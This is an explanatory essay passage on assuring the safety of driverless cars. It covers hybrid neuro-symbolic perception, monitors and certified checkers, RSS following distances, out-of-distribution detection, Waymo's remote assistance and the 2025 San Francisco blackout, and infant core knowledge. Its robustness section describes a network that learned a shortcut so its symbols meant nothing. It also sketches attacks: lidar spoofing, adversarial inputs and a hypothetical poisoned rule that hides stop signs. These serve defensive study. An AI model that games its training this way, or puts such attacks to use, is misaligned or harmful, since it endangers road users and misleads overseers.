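Rules can also be useful even if they only show that something is wrong. *A hybrid-ai approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a network that predicts whether another vehicle is about to cut in. A knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, runs alongside the network and contains information about the current traffic and the network's training data. The system uses this information to assess whether the prediction can be trusted now and for the next two seconds, which gives a driver or a safety system some warning.

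The researchers showed one scenario in which the traffic resembled the training data and another in which a motorcycle appeared. The training data contained no motorcycles, so the graph marked the prediction in the second scenario as unreliable. The network might well have given a confident answer about the motorcycle. But two scenarios are too few to show how often the check would work, and a person or software must identify the motorcycle first. If the perception software had labelled it a car, the graph would probably not have marked the prediction as unreliable.

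Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, aim to detect an attack on lidar by comparing what different sensors imply about the relations between objects. A camera measures direction well but distance badly, so an attacker who tampers with the lidar data can shift a van's apparent position more than 40 metres along the camera's line of sight while its outline still overlaps the van in the image by over 90%. A check that compares one object at a time therefore misses the attack.

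For each sensor, the system builds a *scene graph*, a list of statements such as "the van is in front of the truck". A large vision-language model produces the graph for the camera image, and geometric rules produce the lidar graph. In a simulated example, the two graphs disagreed about the van and the truck, which exposed the attack. The disagreement by itself doesn't show which sensor is wrong. This was a feasibility study, and a practical system would also need a low rate of false alarms, since the sensors will sometimes disagree even without an attack.

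The most ambitious design is still a proposal. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) uses psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A network classifies each object quickly. If its confidence is low and there is time, a reasoning program evaluates other hypotheses and runs further queries on the image.

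They argue that a network trained only on images can never classify perfectly. A cyclist is someone who rides a wheeled vehicle and propels it herself, and there is no limit to how such a person might look. If flowers cover the frame of her bicycle, the network may misclassify her. A reasoning program could check for flowers, detect them, and infer that they don't affect whether she is a cyclist.

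When there is no time to reason, they suggest that the network report a *credible set*, the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. For a person pushing a bicycle, the network might give 0.55 to "cyclist", 0.40 to "pedestrian" and 0.05 to "car". At a 95% level, the set contains "cyclist" and "pedestrian", so the car should act in a way that is safe for both. If the probabilities are calibrated, the right class is in the set at least 95% of the time.

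This is a good way to use an uncertain answer, but 95% is far too low for a street with thousands of pedestrians. At 99%, the set would already include all three classes, and the car would have to find an action that suits them all, which may not exist. A larger set also doesn't help with a llama if "llama" is not one of the classes.

### Symbols that depend on the network

The case for rules often depends on correct input. Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) write in *AUTO-DISCERN* that their system, which makes driving decisions from 35 written rules, will in theory never decide wrongly "as long as the rules are correct and system input is correct". They tested it on hand-annotated frames, so the test didn't examine whether the input would be correct. The condition still applies to *Patronus* (Pal, 2026), a hybrid driving system that reads the positions and types of other road users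 directly from the simulator.

Gilpin and Ilievski argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* that, with common sense, Uber's software would have inferred before the Tempe crash that something moving in mid-road was probably a pedestrian. But for most of the crucial seconds, the software had recorded Herzberg as either a stationary object or a vehicle moving along the next lane. A rule for identifying pedestrians this way would probably have produced no conclusion, because the symbols that should have triggered it were wrong.

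Salay and Czarnecki discuss a version of this problem. Their reasoning program gets information about the world only through queries about the image, which neural networks answer, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should do better than a single network. They reply that each query can draw on different features. The network for cyclists doesn't have to learn to recognise flowers, because another network already does, and the rules can combine their outputs in ways that no training example contained.

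This is a good argument that reasoning can extend a system's abilities, but every question adds a chance of error. If a conclusion depends on five answers, each independently right 98% of the time, all five are right only about 90% of the time. Rules that accept any of several pieces of evidence can reduce this risk, while long chains of inference increase it.

A rule therefore helps most when the symbols it uses are more reliable than the one it corrects. The red-light rule makes sense by this standard because a row of crossing cars may be much easier to detect than a small light in the rain. It would be less useful in fog that hides both. The correlation between the errors matters here as it does for redundant sensors, and developers have to measure it in the same laborious way.

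Proofs have the same limit here as with perception contracts. An engineer could prove that, whatever symbols a program receives, it never deletes a cyclist who has passed behind a car. But only statistical evidence can show that the network detects cyclists before they disappear.

### Missing rules and exceptions

Rules can fail even when the symbols are right. "Plants don't walk on the street" is about as reliable as common sense gets, but single images don't show movement, so a system that works from them will probably check for plants *standing* on the street instead. After a storm, a tree may be lying across the street, and the rule would then push the system away from the correct label. This would do no harm in a car that stops for any large object, but a car that expects the supposed pedestrian to move might wait a long time.

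Logicians have a standard way to handle this, called *default reasoning*. A default holds unless a known exception applies, and the system withdraws the conclusion if it learns of one later. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, for example, the car by default changes lanes to pass an obstacle, but not if the other lane is occupied. The system can also handle a 35 mph speed sign that tape has made look like 85, because a rule compares the limit read from the sign with a reasonable speed for the surroundings and takes the lower. The rule doesn't help when the network reads a limit too low, such as 35 instead of 85 on a fast road.

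Kothawade and colleagues say that the number of rules people use for driving isn't very large. That may be true of the default rules, but they have many exceptions. A green light means "go" unless an officer is holding up a hand, and the officer's signal counts unless she is directing a different lane. Each exception is easy to write down once someone has thought of it, but writing rules by hand still leaves a long tail of rare exceptions. Even so, one general rule may cover cases that would otherwise need thousands of labelled images.

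Rules can also conflict. The Waymo cars that moved off to clear the way for a school bus applied a rule that is good in other situations. Pal ranks rules in six tiers, with human life at the top and comfort at the bottom, and allows the car to break a traffic law only to protect people or avoid a collision. This ranking settles many conflicts and shows regulators the priorities, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two rules in the same tier, such as staying stopped for a school bus and making way for an ambulance behind.

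Software can check a set of rules for contradictions and for situations in which no rule applies, but it can't check whether the rules describe streets correctly. To check that, developers need people who know the streets and records of the cases in which the rules turned out to be wrong.

Computing time is also a limit. *AUTO-DISCERN* took up to 0.87 seconds to decide on a single frame on an ordinary laptop processor from the 2010s. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres in that time, before it begins to brake. Faster computers help, but computing time can grow quickly with the number of objects, as the Suchan group's figures show.

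### Robustness and attacks through the rules

Advocates of hybrid AI often say that rules make a system more robust. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, put this to the test. They took pairs of systems that began with the same kind of network. In one, further neural layers produced the answer. In the other, the network produced symbols, and a program of rules derived the answer from them. The attacks made small changes to the input, chosen to cause errors, and the last two columns give the share of each system's accuracy that was lost:

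| Task | Accuracy, network only | Accuracy, with rules | Loss under attack, network only | Loss under attack, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Add five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3% | 99.1% | 10.4% |
| Classify small photographs | 77.2% | 71.3% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 81.8% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Decide whether a path joins two dots | 72.6% | 73.4% | 71.3% | 99.0% |
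| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% | 86.9% |

The rules helped greatly with addition, which is exact and has no exceptions. A network given five digits struggled to learn it from examples. For the photographs, the rules linked classes to general facts, such as that planes and ships are both means of transport. These rules made the system less accurate and barely more robust. For leaves, dots and words, the rules made the system easier to attack. Knowledge about traffic seems closer to the facts about planes and ships than to addition, although some of it, such as the geometry of hidden objects, is nearly as exact as addition.

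The task with the dots shows another danger. The network was supposed to output where the dots were and which points were connected, so that the rules could look for a path. When Richards and colleagues plotted the symbols, they had no relation to the picture. The network had learned to get the right answer by switching a single imaginary dot on or off. The researchers had corrected only the final answer during training, so the symbols did not have to mean what their names implied.

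An engineer who read the rules would have found nothing wrong with them. But because the system had symbols, the researchers could compare them with the image and discover the shortcut, which would have been much harder in an ordinary network. Labelling the symbols themselves during training would make such shortcuts less likely, but would take more manual work.

Attackers can also target the knowledge directly. *Responsible AI in the automotive industry* (Müller, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes one use case in which knowledge of the scene defeats an attack on perception, and another in which poisoned knowledge may allow an attack to evade a hybrid system. In a hypothetical version of the second, someone with access to the rules could add an exception under which a stop sign with a certain sticker on its post counts as an advertisement. The network would recognise the sign correctly, but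 the rules would then remove it from the description.

Developers can defend a small set of rules fairly well because a reviewer can read every change before it reaches the cars. This is an advantage over a network with 500 million weights, but it shrinks as the knowledge grows, since nobody will read a graph of several million facts that a program collected from the internet.

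## Independent checks, monitors and fallbacks

The rules that a car must never break can fit on a few pages, even if the network that drives it has 500 million weights. Many engineers therefore want a much simpler program to block the network's dangerous decisions. If that program is correct and the network can't override it, the network can make mistakes without causing a crash.

The Boeing 777 already works this way, according to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021). It has a sophisticated controller and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. In the general version, called the Simplex architecture, engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always avoid an accident. The complex controller stays in charge only while the vehicle is in one of those states. If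 a car drives towards a wall at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 4 m/s², the simple controller has to take over 28 metres from the wall.

This calculation is easy. On a street, the difficulty is finding out where the wall is.

### A provably safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out the best-known rules for a check of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS puts into mathematics five rules that they call common sense, such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't stop them from hitting it.

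For a car that follows another, they assume that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes less hard than the front car. To avoid a collision even then, the rear car needs a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration, b its weakest braking, and B the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

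Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 7.9 metres and speeds up to 16.5 m/s. It then needs 34.0 metres to stop. The front car stops in 14.1 metres, so the gap has to be 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The gap was safe a moment earlier, so there is just enough room to do this. A car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule therefore never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

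The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than B. To be certain, a designer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, which removes the last term and raises the gap to 41.9 metres. But a car that left so much room in city traffic would hold up the cars behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, which determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

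The proof also takes the gap and the front car's speed as given. If the perception network misses the front car, the RSS check has no gap to test, and the car passes at any speed. Smaller errors can also make the gap unsafe. If the front car's speed is estimated at 15 m/s but is really 10 m/s, the car keeps a gap of 27.8 metres when it needs 35.7, so it is almost 8 metres too close. As with a perception contract, the proof about motion can't establish safety without evidence that perception is accurate enough.

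Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat a missed object as a sensing error and deal with it separately. They propose having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. They argue that, with this design, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a rate of one death per billion hours. As with any redundant sensors, the errors have to be almost perfectly independent. If two subsystems would fail together once in a billion hours when their errors are independent, a correlation of only 0.01 would make them fail together about once in three million hours.

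### Evidence that a small checker can confirm

A monitor with its own perception could catch a car that the main network missed. But Jackson and colleagues doubt that such a monitor can be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent most collisions, and tolerant enough not to brake without cause. For example, a monitor that brakes when more than 10% of the lidar points ahead are close may miss a motorcycle, which reflects fewer points. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but make the car brake for snowflakes. Software that filters out snow properly is much more complicated, and engineers would have to verify it too.

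Their alternative, *certified control*, relies on the fact that checking an answer, such as a route through a maze, is often much easier than finding it. The main system has to submit a certificate with each action it proposes, giving evidence that the action is safe. A small checker examines the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence isn't good enough.

For driving straight ahead, the evidence consists of lidar points. The main system selects them after removing those it has classified as snow. The lidar signs each reading cryptographically, so the main system can leave points out but can't invent any. The checker then tests three properties:

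- *Distance:* every point is at least a stopping distance away.
- *Spread:* the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the space the car will pass through to the top.
- *Density:* the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

A reflection from 50 metres away shows that nothing blocked the laser pulse for those 50 metres. If the gaps between such reflections are at most 20 cm wide and 30 cm high, no obstacle that exceeds both dimensions can be within the stopping distance. If the main system overlooks a parked car, it can't supply any reflections from the road behind the car. The gap is then too large, so the checker rejects the certificate.

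This avoids much of the specification gap, because nobody has to define a pedestrian or a llama. The checker requires positive evidence that a space is empty, so a failure to detect something doesn't count as proof that nothing is there.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates when the lane was clear apart from confetti. When the researchers made the main system filter out the cables, the checker rejected its certificates. The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that produces the certificates has 2,162, most of them in standard libraries. The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines work correctly. They also used an automated solver to confirm, for up to 100 lidar points, that passing the three tests rules out an obstacle of the stated size.

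*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, describes a related design that adds tests of how objects move. They simulated a bicycle crossing the road, based on the Uber crash in Tempe. The checker found the bicycle too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. The only classes it uses are road surface and everything else, so it wouldn't have mattered that Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

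The method has practical limits. Lidar scans in rows, which spread further apart with distance. If the rows are 2° apart, they are about 1.5 metres apart at 42 metres, and a small child could fit between them. The car would need a denser lidar or a lower speed. The checker also can't tell a paper bag from a rock, and it may brake when an action is safe but the main system failed to assemble the evidence for it, which could cause a crash on a freeway.

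The more basic limit is that the certificate establishes only that space is empty. A lane closed by cones is often empty, so the lidar would show a clear path into it. The road beside a stopped school bus may also be clear until a child steps out. Such a checker might have prevented the Uber crash, but it would probably have prevented few of the violations behind Waymo's recalls. Engineers could also require evidence that a lane is open, but they would first have to specify what counts as such evidence.

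### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo operates the largest driverless fleet. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) described a separate system on board each car that monitors every path the driving software proposes. The system compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo added this system because it considers a single network that turns pixels into steering commands too hard to understand.

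Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. So the layer is partly learned, unlike a 32-line checker. Engineers may be able to prove that it enforces a fixed limit on speed or braking, but whatever it learned from data needs the same kind of statistical evidence as the driving software.

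A learned checker can still be very useful. If it blocks 90% of the dangerous paths, the car drives only a tenth of them. But the 90% has to be measured on paths that the driving software gets wrong, because both systems may fail in the same scenes. In its description, Waymo doesn't give such a figure or explain whether the layer interprets the sensor data itself. If the layer uses the planner's description of the scene, it will accept a path through a pedestrian the perception software missed.

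Events since August give some reason for caution. Waymo cars kept entering closed freeway lanes that autumn, which a check against traffic laws should prevent. The layer may have lacked the information that the lanes were closed, or it may have approved the paths for some other reason. Neither would be surprising in a system that has to interpret cones. The layer may also have prevented many violations that nobody heard about.

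### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether the input resembles anything in the training data. It gives each image a familiarity score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. The car can then slow down, stop or contact a person. Such a monitor would be very valuable if it worked for everything that can appear on a street, because developers could then let the network drive only in scenes like those they had tested.

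Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable in general. They call it *learnable* if a single method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the performance of the best possible monitor as the data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later.

One obstacle is that unfamiliar objects can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose the training data contain pedestrians but no scooter riders, and a parked car hides people's legs in 10% of the pedestrian images and 50% of the rider images. The monitor can't distinguish the two groups in those images, so it has to flag all of them or none. If flagging a pedestrian is as bad as missing a rider, it should flag them only when riders make up more than a sixth of the people on the street. But the training data contain no information about how common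 riders will be, so any method will produce the same monitor for a city full of scooters as for a city with none, and that monitor will be wrong for one of them.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, since the training data don't show the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For a basic type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,200,000 possible one-megapixel colour images. The theorem guarantees success given enough data, which could be far more than anyone will ever collect.

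Fang and colleagues also identify more useful conditions under which detection is learnable. For example, it is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. It can also be learnable when familiar data has only finitely many possible sources and these meet a further technical condition. They conclude that developers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

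Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Roughly, the weaker definition lets the amount of data needed depend on the problem, while the stricter one requires a single limit for all problems. This helps explain why detectors often work reasonably well in practice. It is less useful for a guarantee, because a developer who doesn't know what inputs the detector will encounter may not know when there is enough data.

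A llama on a street is the easier case because it looks unlike any road user in the data. A scooter rider is harder, and a police officer who overrides a green light may not look unfamiliar at all, because only the meaning of the scene is unusual.

False alarms are another problem. In the earlier long-tail example, 0.2% of ten-second scenes were of a new kind. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of these but also 1% of familiar scenes. In 100,000 scenes, it would catch 190 of the 200 new ones and raise 998 false alarms. An alarm would sound about every 14 minutes, and about five out of six would be false.

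Conditions that engineers have named in advance are easier to monitor. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* recommends that a car continually compare its surroundings with its operational design domain and stop safely when it leaves that domain. A car can measure rain, darkness or a lost data connection fairly directly, but this check won't detect a carnival on a dry afternoon.

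### Stopping and asking for help

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a fallback that brings it to what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, usually parked somewhere out of the way. The car can then contact a remote human, who may be able to use common sense to work out what the software could not.

A Waymo car can send a request to a remote agent, who looks at live pictures from its cameras. Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, explains that the agent may choose a lane or suggest a path. The driving software stays in control and can reject the advice. The median connection delay each way is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and the agent also needs time to understand the scene.

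The US Senate asked about these agents at a hearing on 4 February 2026. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, confirmed that some work in the Philippines but had no breakdown of their numbers. Thirteen days later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

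Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate how much spare capacity it has. The monitor in the example above would send about three alarms a minute to an agent with 43 moving cars, so Waymo's cars presumably request help much less often.

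Remote human agents can supply common sense that a car lacks, but their advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. About half of Waymo's remote agents work abroad and need only a local driving licence, which may matter because school bus rules differ between countries. The published findings don't establish where this agent was or why the advice was wrong.

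A safety case therefore has to include an error rate for the advice and a limit on how many cars can need it at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped well early in the outage. By evening, the cars were sending more requests than the agents could handle, and cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

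Waymo counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call took 53 minutes to get through, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

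A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and 70 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, the agents get about 17 requests a minute and can easily keep up. Now suppose that during a blackout every car needs help after ten minutes of driving. The agents can release 70 cars a minute, and each drives for ten minutes, so only about 700 can be moving at any time while the other 300 are stopped in the road.

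Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service earlier. This is a fair description of the bottleneck, but the cars' limited understanding of the situation contributed to it, because they sent separate requests about a single power cut. A person who has passed three dark traffic lights realises that the power is out and expects the fourth to be dark too.

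Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo responded by updating its software to give the cars information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the number of requests for help in the next blackout, but it may not do so in an evacuation or a flood, when a single event could again leave many cars needing help.

Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that federal standards test what a car does when its confidence drops and define what a remote helper may authorise. A company could test part of its earthquake readiness by having hundreds of cars request help at the same moment, in a simulation or on a closed site.

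It would also have to test the cars with no connection at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December blackout disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are designed to pull over if they lose contact. In an earthquake, a car would have to do this without remote help and without blocking a fire station or an ambulance's only route.

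## Built-in knowledge, from infants to machines

A car that has lost its connection can use only the knowledge it has on board. Most of this knowledge comes from training, but engineers can also build in structure or facts before training starts. Evolution may do something similar for young infants. They seem to expect a ball that rolls behind a screen to go on existing, and some psychologists think they are born with this expectation. The same expectation could help a car, since the Cruise taxi and the Waymo car with the hidden officer both made mistakes about something out of sight.

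### What infants expect

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) argues that infants have at least six systems of *core knowledge* that work from birth and that humans share with many other animals. The systems represent objects, places, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Each covers only a few abstract properties. The object system represents things as solid bodies that persist when hidden and move along continuous paths, but it contains little information about what kind of thing each one is.

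An experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey shows this limit. Ten-month-old infants watched a toy duck and a shoe come out from behind a screen one at a time, on opposite sides. When the researchers removed the screen, the infants seemed no more surprised to find one object than two. Other tests showed that they had noticed the difference between the two. They apparently tracked objects by movement rather than appearance.

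Uber's software in Tempe did the opposite, discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. A tracker that followed the infants' rule would have kept them, but it would also make the infants' mistake. If a man walked behind a van and a woman came out the other side, it would treat them as one person.

The other systems are just as limited. Newborns can match a series of sounds to a picture with the same number of objects when the choice is between 4 and 12, but not when it is between 4 and 8. Disoriented toddlers in a rectangular room use the room's shape to look for a hidden toy and ignore a brightly coloured wall.

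### What looking times can show

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. To test whether infants expect unsupported objects to fall, a researcher first shows them a ball rolling along a platform until they lose interest. The infants then see the ball take the same new path in two events, one with a longer platform and one where the platform is too short and the ball hovers in mid-air. The path is equally new in both, so longer looking at the hovering ball suggests that the infants expected it to fall.

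Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of this kind, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the familiar one before it, which measures the effect of simple novelty. Infants who had lost more interest in the familiar event showed a larger novelty effect but not a larger surprise effect. This is fairly good evidence that surprise is more than a reaction to new sights.

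The surprise effect is small, at 0.29 standard deviations. If looking times followed a bell curve, a random look at an unexpected event would be longer than a random look at an expected one only about 58% of the time. Infants get tired and distracted, so a small effect doesn't necessarily mean a weak expectation, but small studies of it are unreliable. The true effect may also be smaller, since one of two statistical tests showed signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

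Some psychologists reject the method. Paulus (2022) answers "Not anymore" to the question in his title, *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, because he thinks the method relies on too many questionable assumptions. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply that different measures give consistent results. But *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025), which measured the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds, could not clearly rule out chance.

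The evidence about social knowledge has also weakened. A well-known 2007 study found that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in the way. Reinecke (2025) reports in *Are babies moral blank slates?* that a new attempt to replicate the finding calls it into question. Engineers may therefore learn less from infants about other people's intentions, the knowledge a city driver needs most, than about objects.

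Even a reliable expectation may not be innate. A four-month-old has been awake for about 1,000 hours, which is a lot of time to learn that hidden objects still exist. Animal experiments give stronger evidence of innate knowledge. Rats raised in the dark avoided an apparent drop the first time they were in the light, and newly hatched chicks track hidden objects. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree with Spelke that some concepts are innate, but find her six systems too restrictive.

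### The dispute over machines

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, carries this debate over to AI with a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in facts and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a. Marcus thinks AI needs much more of all three.

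Marcus's test case is AlphaZero and its relatives, DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. DeepMind described one of them as starting from a blank slate, but Marcus points out that its programmers had built in the rules, the board layout and a method for searching possible moves. For Go, they also built in the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is equivalent to the original. They left this out for chess, where it is false because pawns move in only one direction.

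MuZero, a later DeepMind program, matched AlphaZero in 2019 without using the games' rules in its search. Instead, it learned its own model of how each game unfolds. So experience could replace one item on Marcus's list, the rules, while another, the search, remained built in.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued against Marcus in a 2017 debate in New York. By Marcus's account, LeCun said that an AI system needed none of ten proposed kinds of built-in structure. LeCun isn't against all built-in structure, though, since he pioneered the convolutional networks described below.

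The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, supports Marcus with evidence from animals. A colt walks within hours and a spider is born ready to hunt, which leaves hardly any time to learn. Yet their genes can't specify the result in detail. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and it takes 37 bits to say where one connection leads. A full wiring diagram would need

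10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times too few. Zador concludes that the genome encodes general rules for wiring a brain, and that compressing everything into so few rules may favour ones that work in many situations. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues have since studied this idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024).

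The argument shows that an animal needs a lot of knowledge before it acts, but not that an engineer has to write that knowledge down. Zador describes evolution as slow learning from the data of countless earlier lives. Similarly, a driverless car leaves the factory with weights that already reflect millions of recorded scenes, so in a sense all of its knowledge is innate. At two bytes per weight, Waymo's 500-million-weight network takes up about a gigabyte, slightly more than the human genome.

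The best-known case against building knowledge in is *The Bitter Lesson* by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all built in what they knew, which helped for a while. Then progress stalled, and a more general method with far more computing power overtook theirs. He advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, a list that covers much of Spelke's.

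Sutton conceded in 2019 that the best vision networks still used convolution and certain symmetries. A year later, researchers at Google showed that vision networks could do without convolution. Their vision transformer, which has much less built-in structure, did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million images but better after 300 million. This supports Sutton, but it also shows that built-in structure can substitute for data. A developer has plenty of data on ordinary traffic but may have only a handful of recordings of officers overriding a green light.

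His lesson is also about which method works best on average in the long run. A chess program can lose games while its developers wait for faster computers without anyone getting hurt.

### Objects built in or learned from video

Researchers can test whether a machine needs a built-in concept of objects by adapting the infant experiments. They show a model videos of possible and impossible events and measure its *surprise*, which here means only the size of its prediction error.

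PLATO, which DeepMind built in 2022, had objects built in. For each frame, it received the outline of every object and kept a separate list of 16 numbers for each of up to eight objects. It learned from simulated videos how the lists change as objects move and interact. A "flat" version described the whole scene with a single list of 128 numbers. The table shows how often each version had the larger error for the impossible video, with 50% as chance:

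| Concept | Object-based | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects follow a continuous path | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects don't change direction without cause | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects persist | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep features such as their shape | 66% | 49% |

Representing the scene as objects made a large difference for persistence and solidity, and almost none for changes of direction. PLATO still had to learn, since it showed no surprise effect without training, but the equivalent of 28 hours of video was enough. The comparison favours PLATO somewhat because the simulator supplied the objects' outlines and tracked each object from frame to frame, whereas a car has to do both from its sensor data.

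Garrido, Ballas, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite approach in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They used V-JEPA, a model from Meta that has no built-in representation of objects. During training, V-JEPA receives a video with parts hidden. One network turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, and another predicts the lists for the hidden parts. Since the model doesn't predict pixels, it can ignore details such as the flutter of leaves.

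V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a test with simple simulated scenes. A model that predicts pixels and two large language models that accept video were close to chance. V-JEPA was still right in over 70% of pairs when trained on only 128 hours of unique video, although that video was repeated about 2,000 times. Garrido and colleagues conclude that core knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired.

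On two other tests, V-JEPA scored 66% and 62%, and it did no better than an untrained network at detecting impossible collisions or objects that pass through each other. Both abilities matter a great deal in driving. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or a system may have to handle objects to learn about them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also casts doubt on whether watching is enough.

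The two results are compatible. PLATO beat one particular flat design, which doesn't show that every flat design must fail. The original *IntPhys* (2018) had already found that models did better when they predicted the outlines of objects than when they predicted pixels. In all three successes, the model predicts something more abstract than pixels, such as objects or a learned description.

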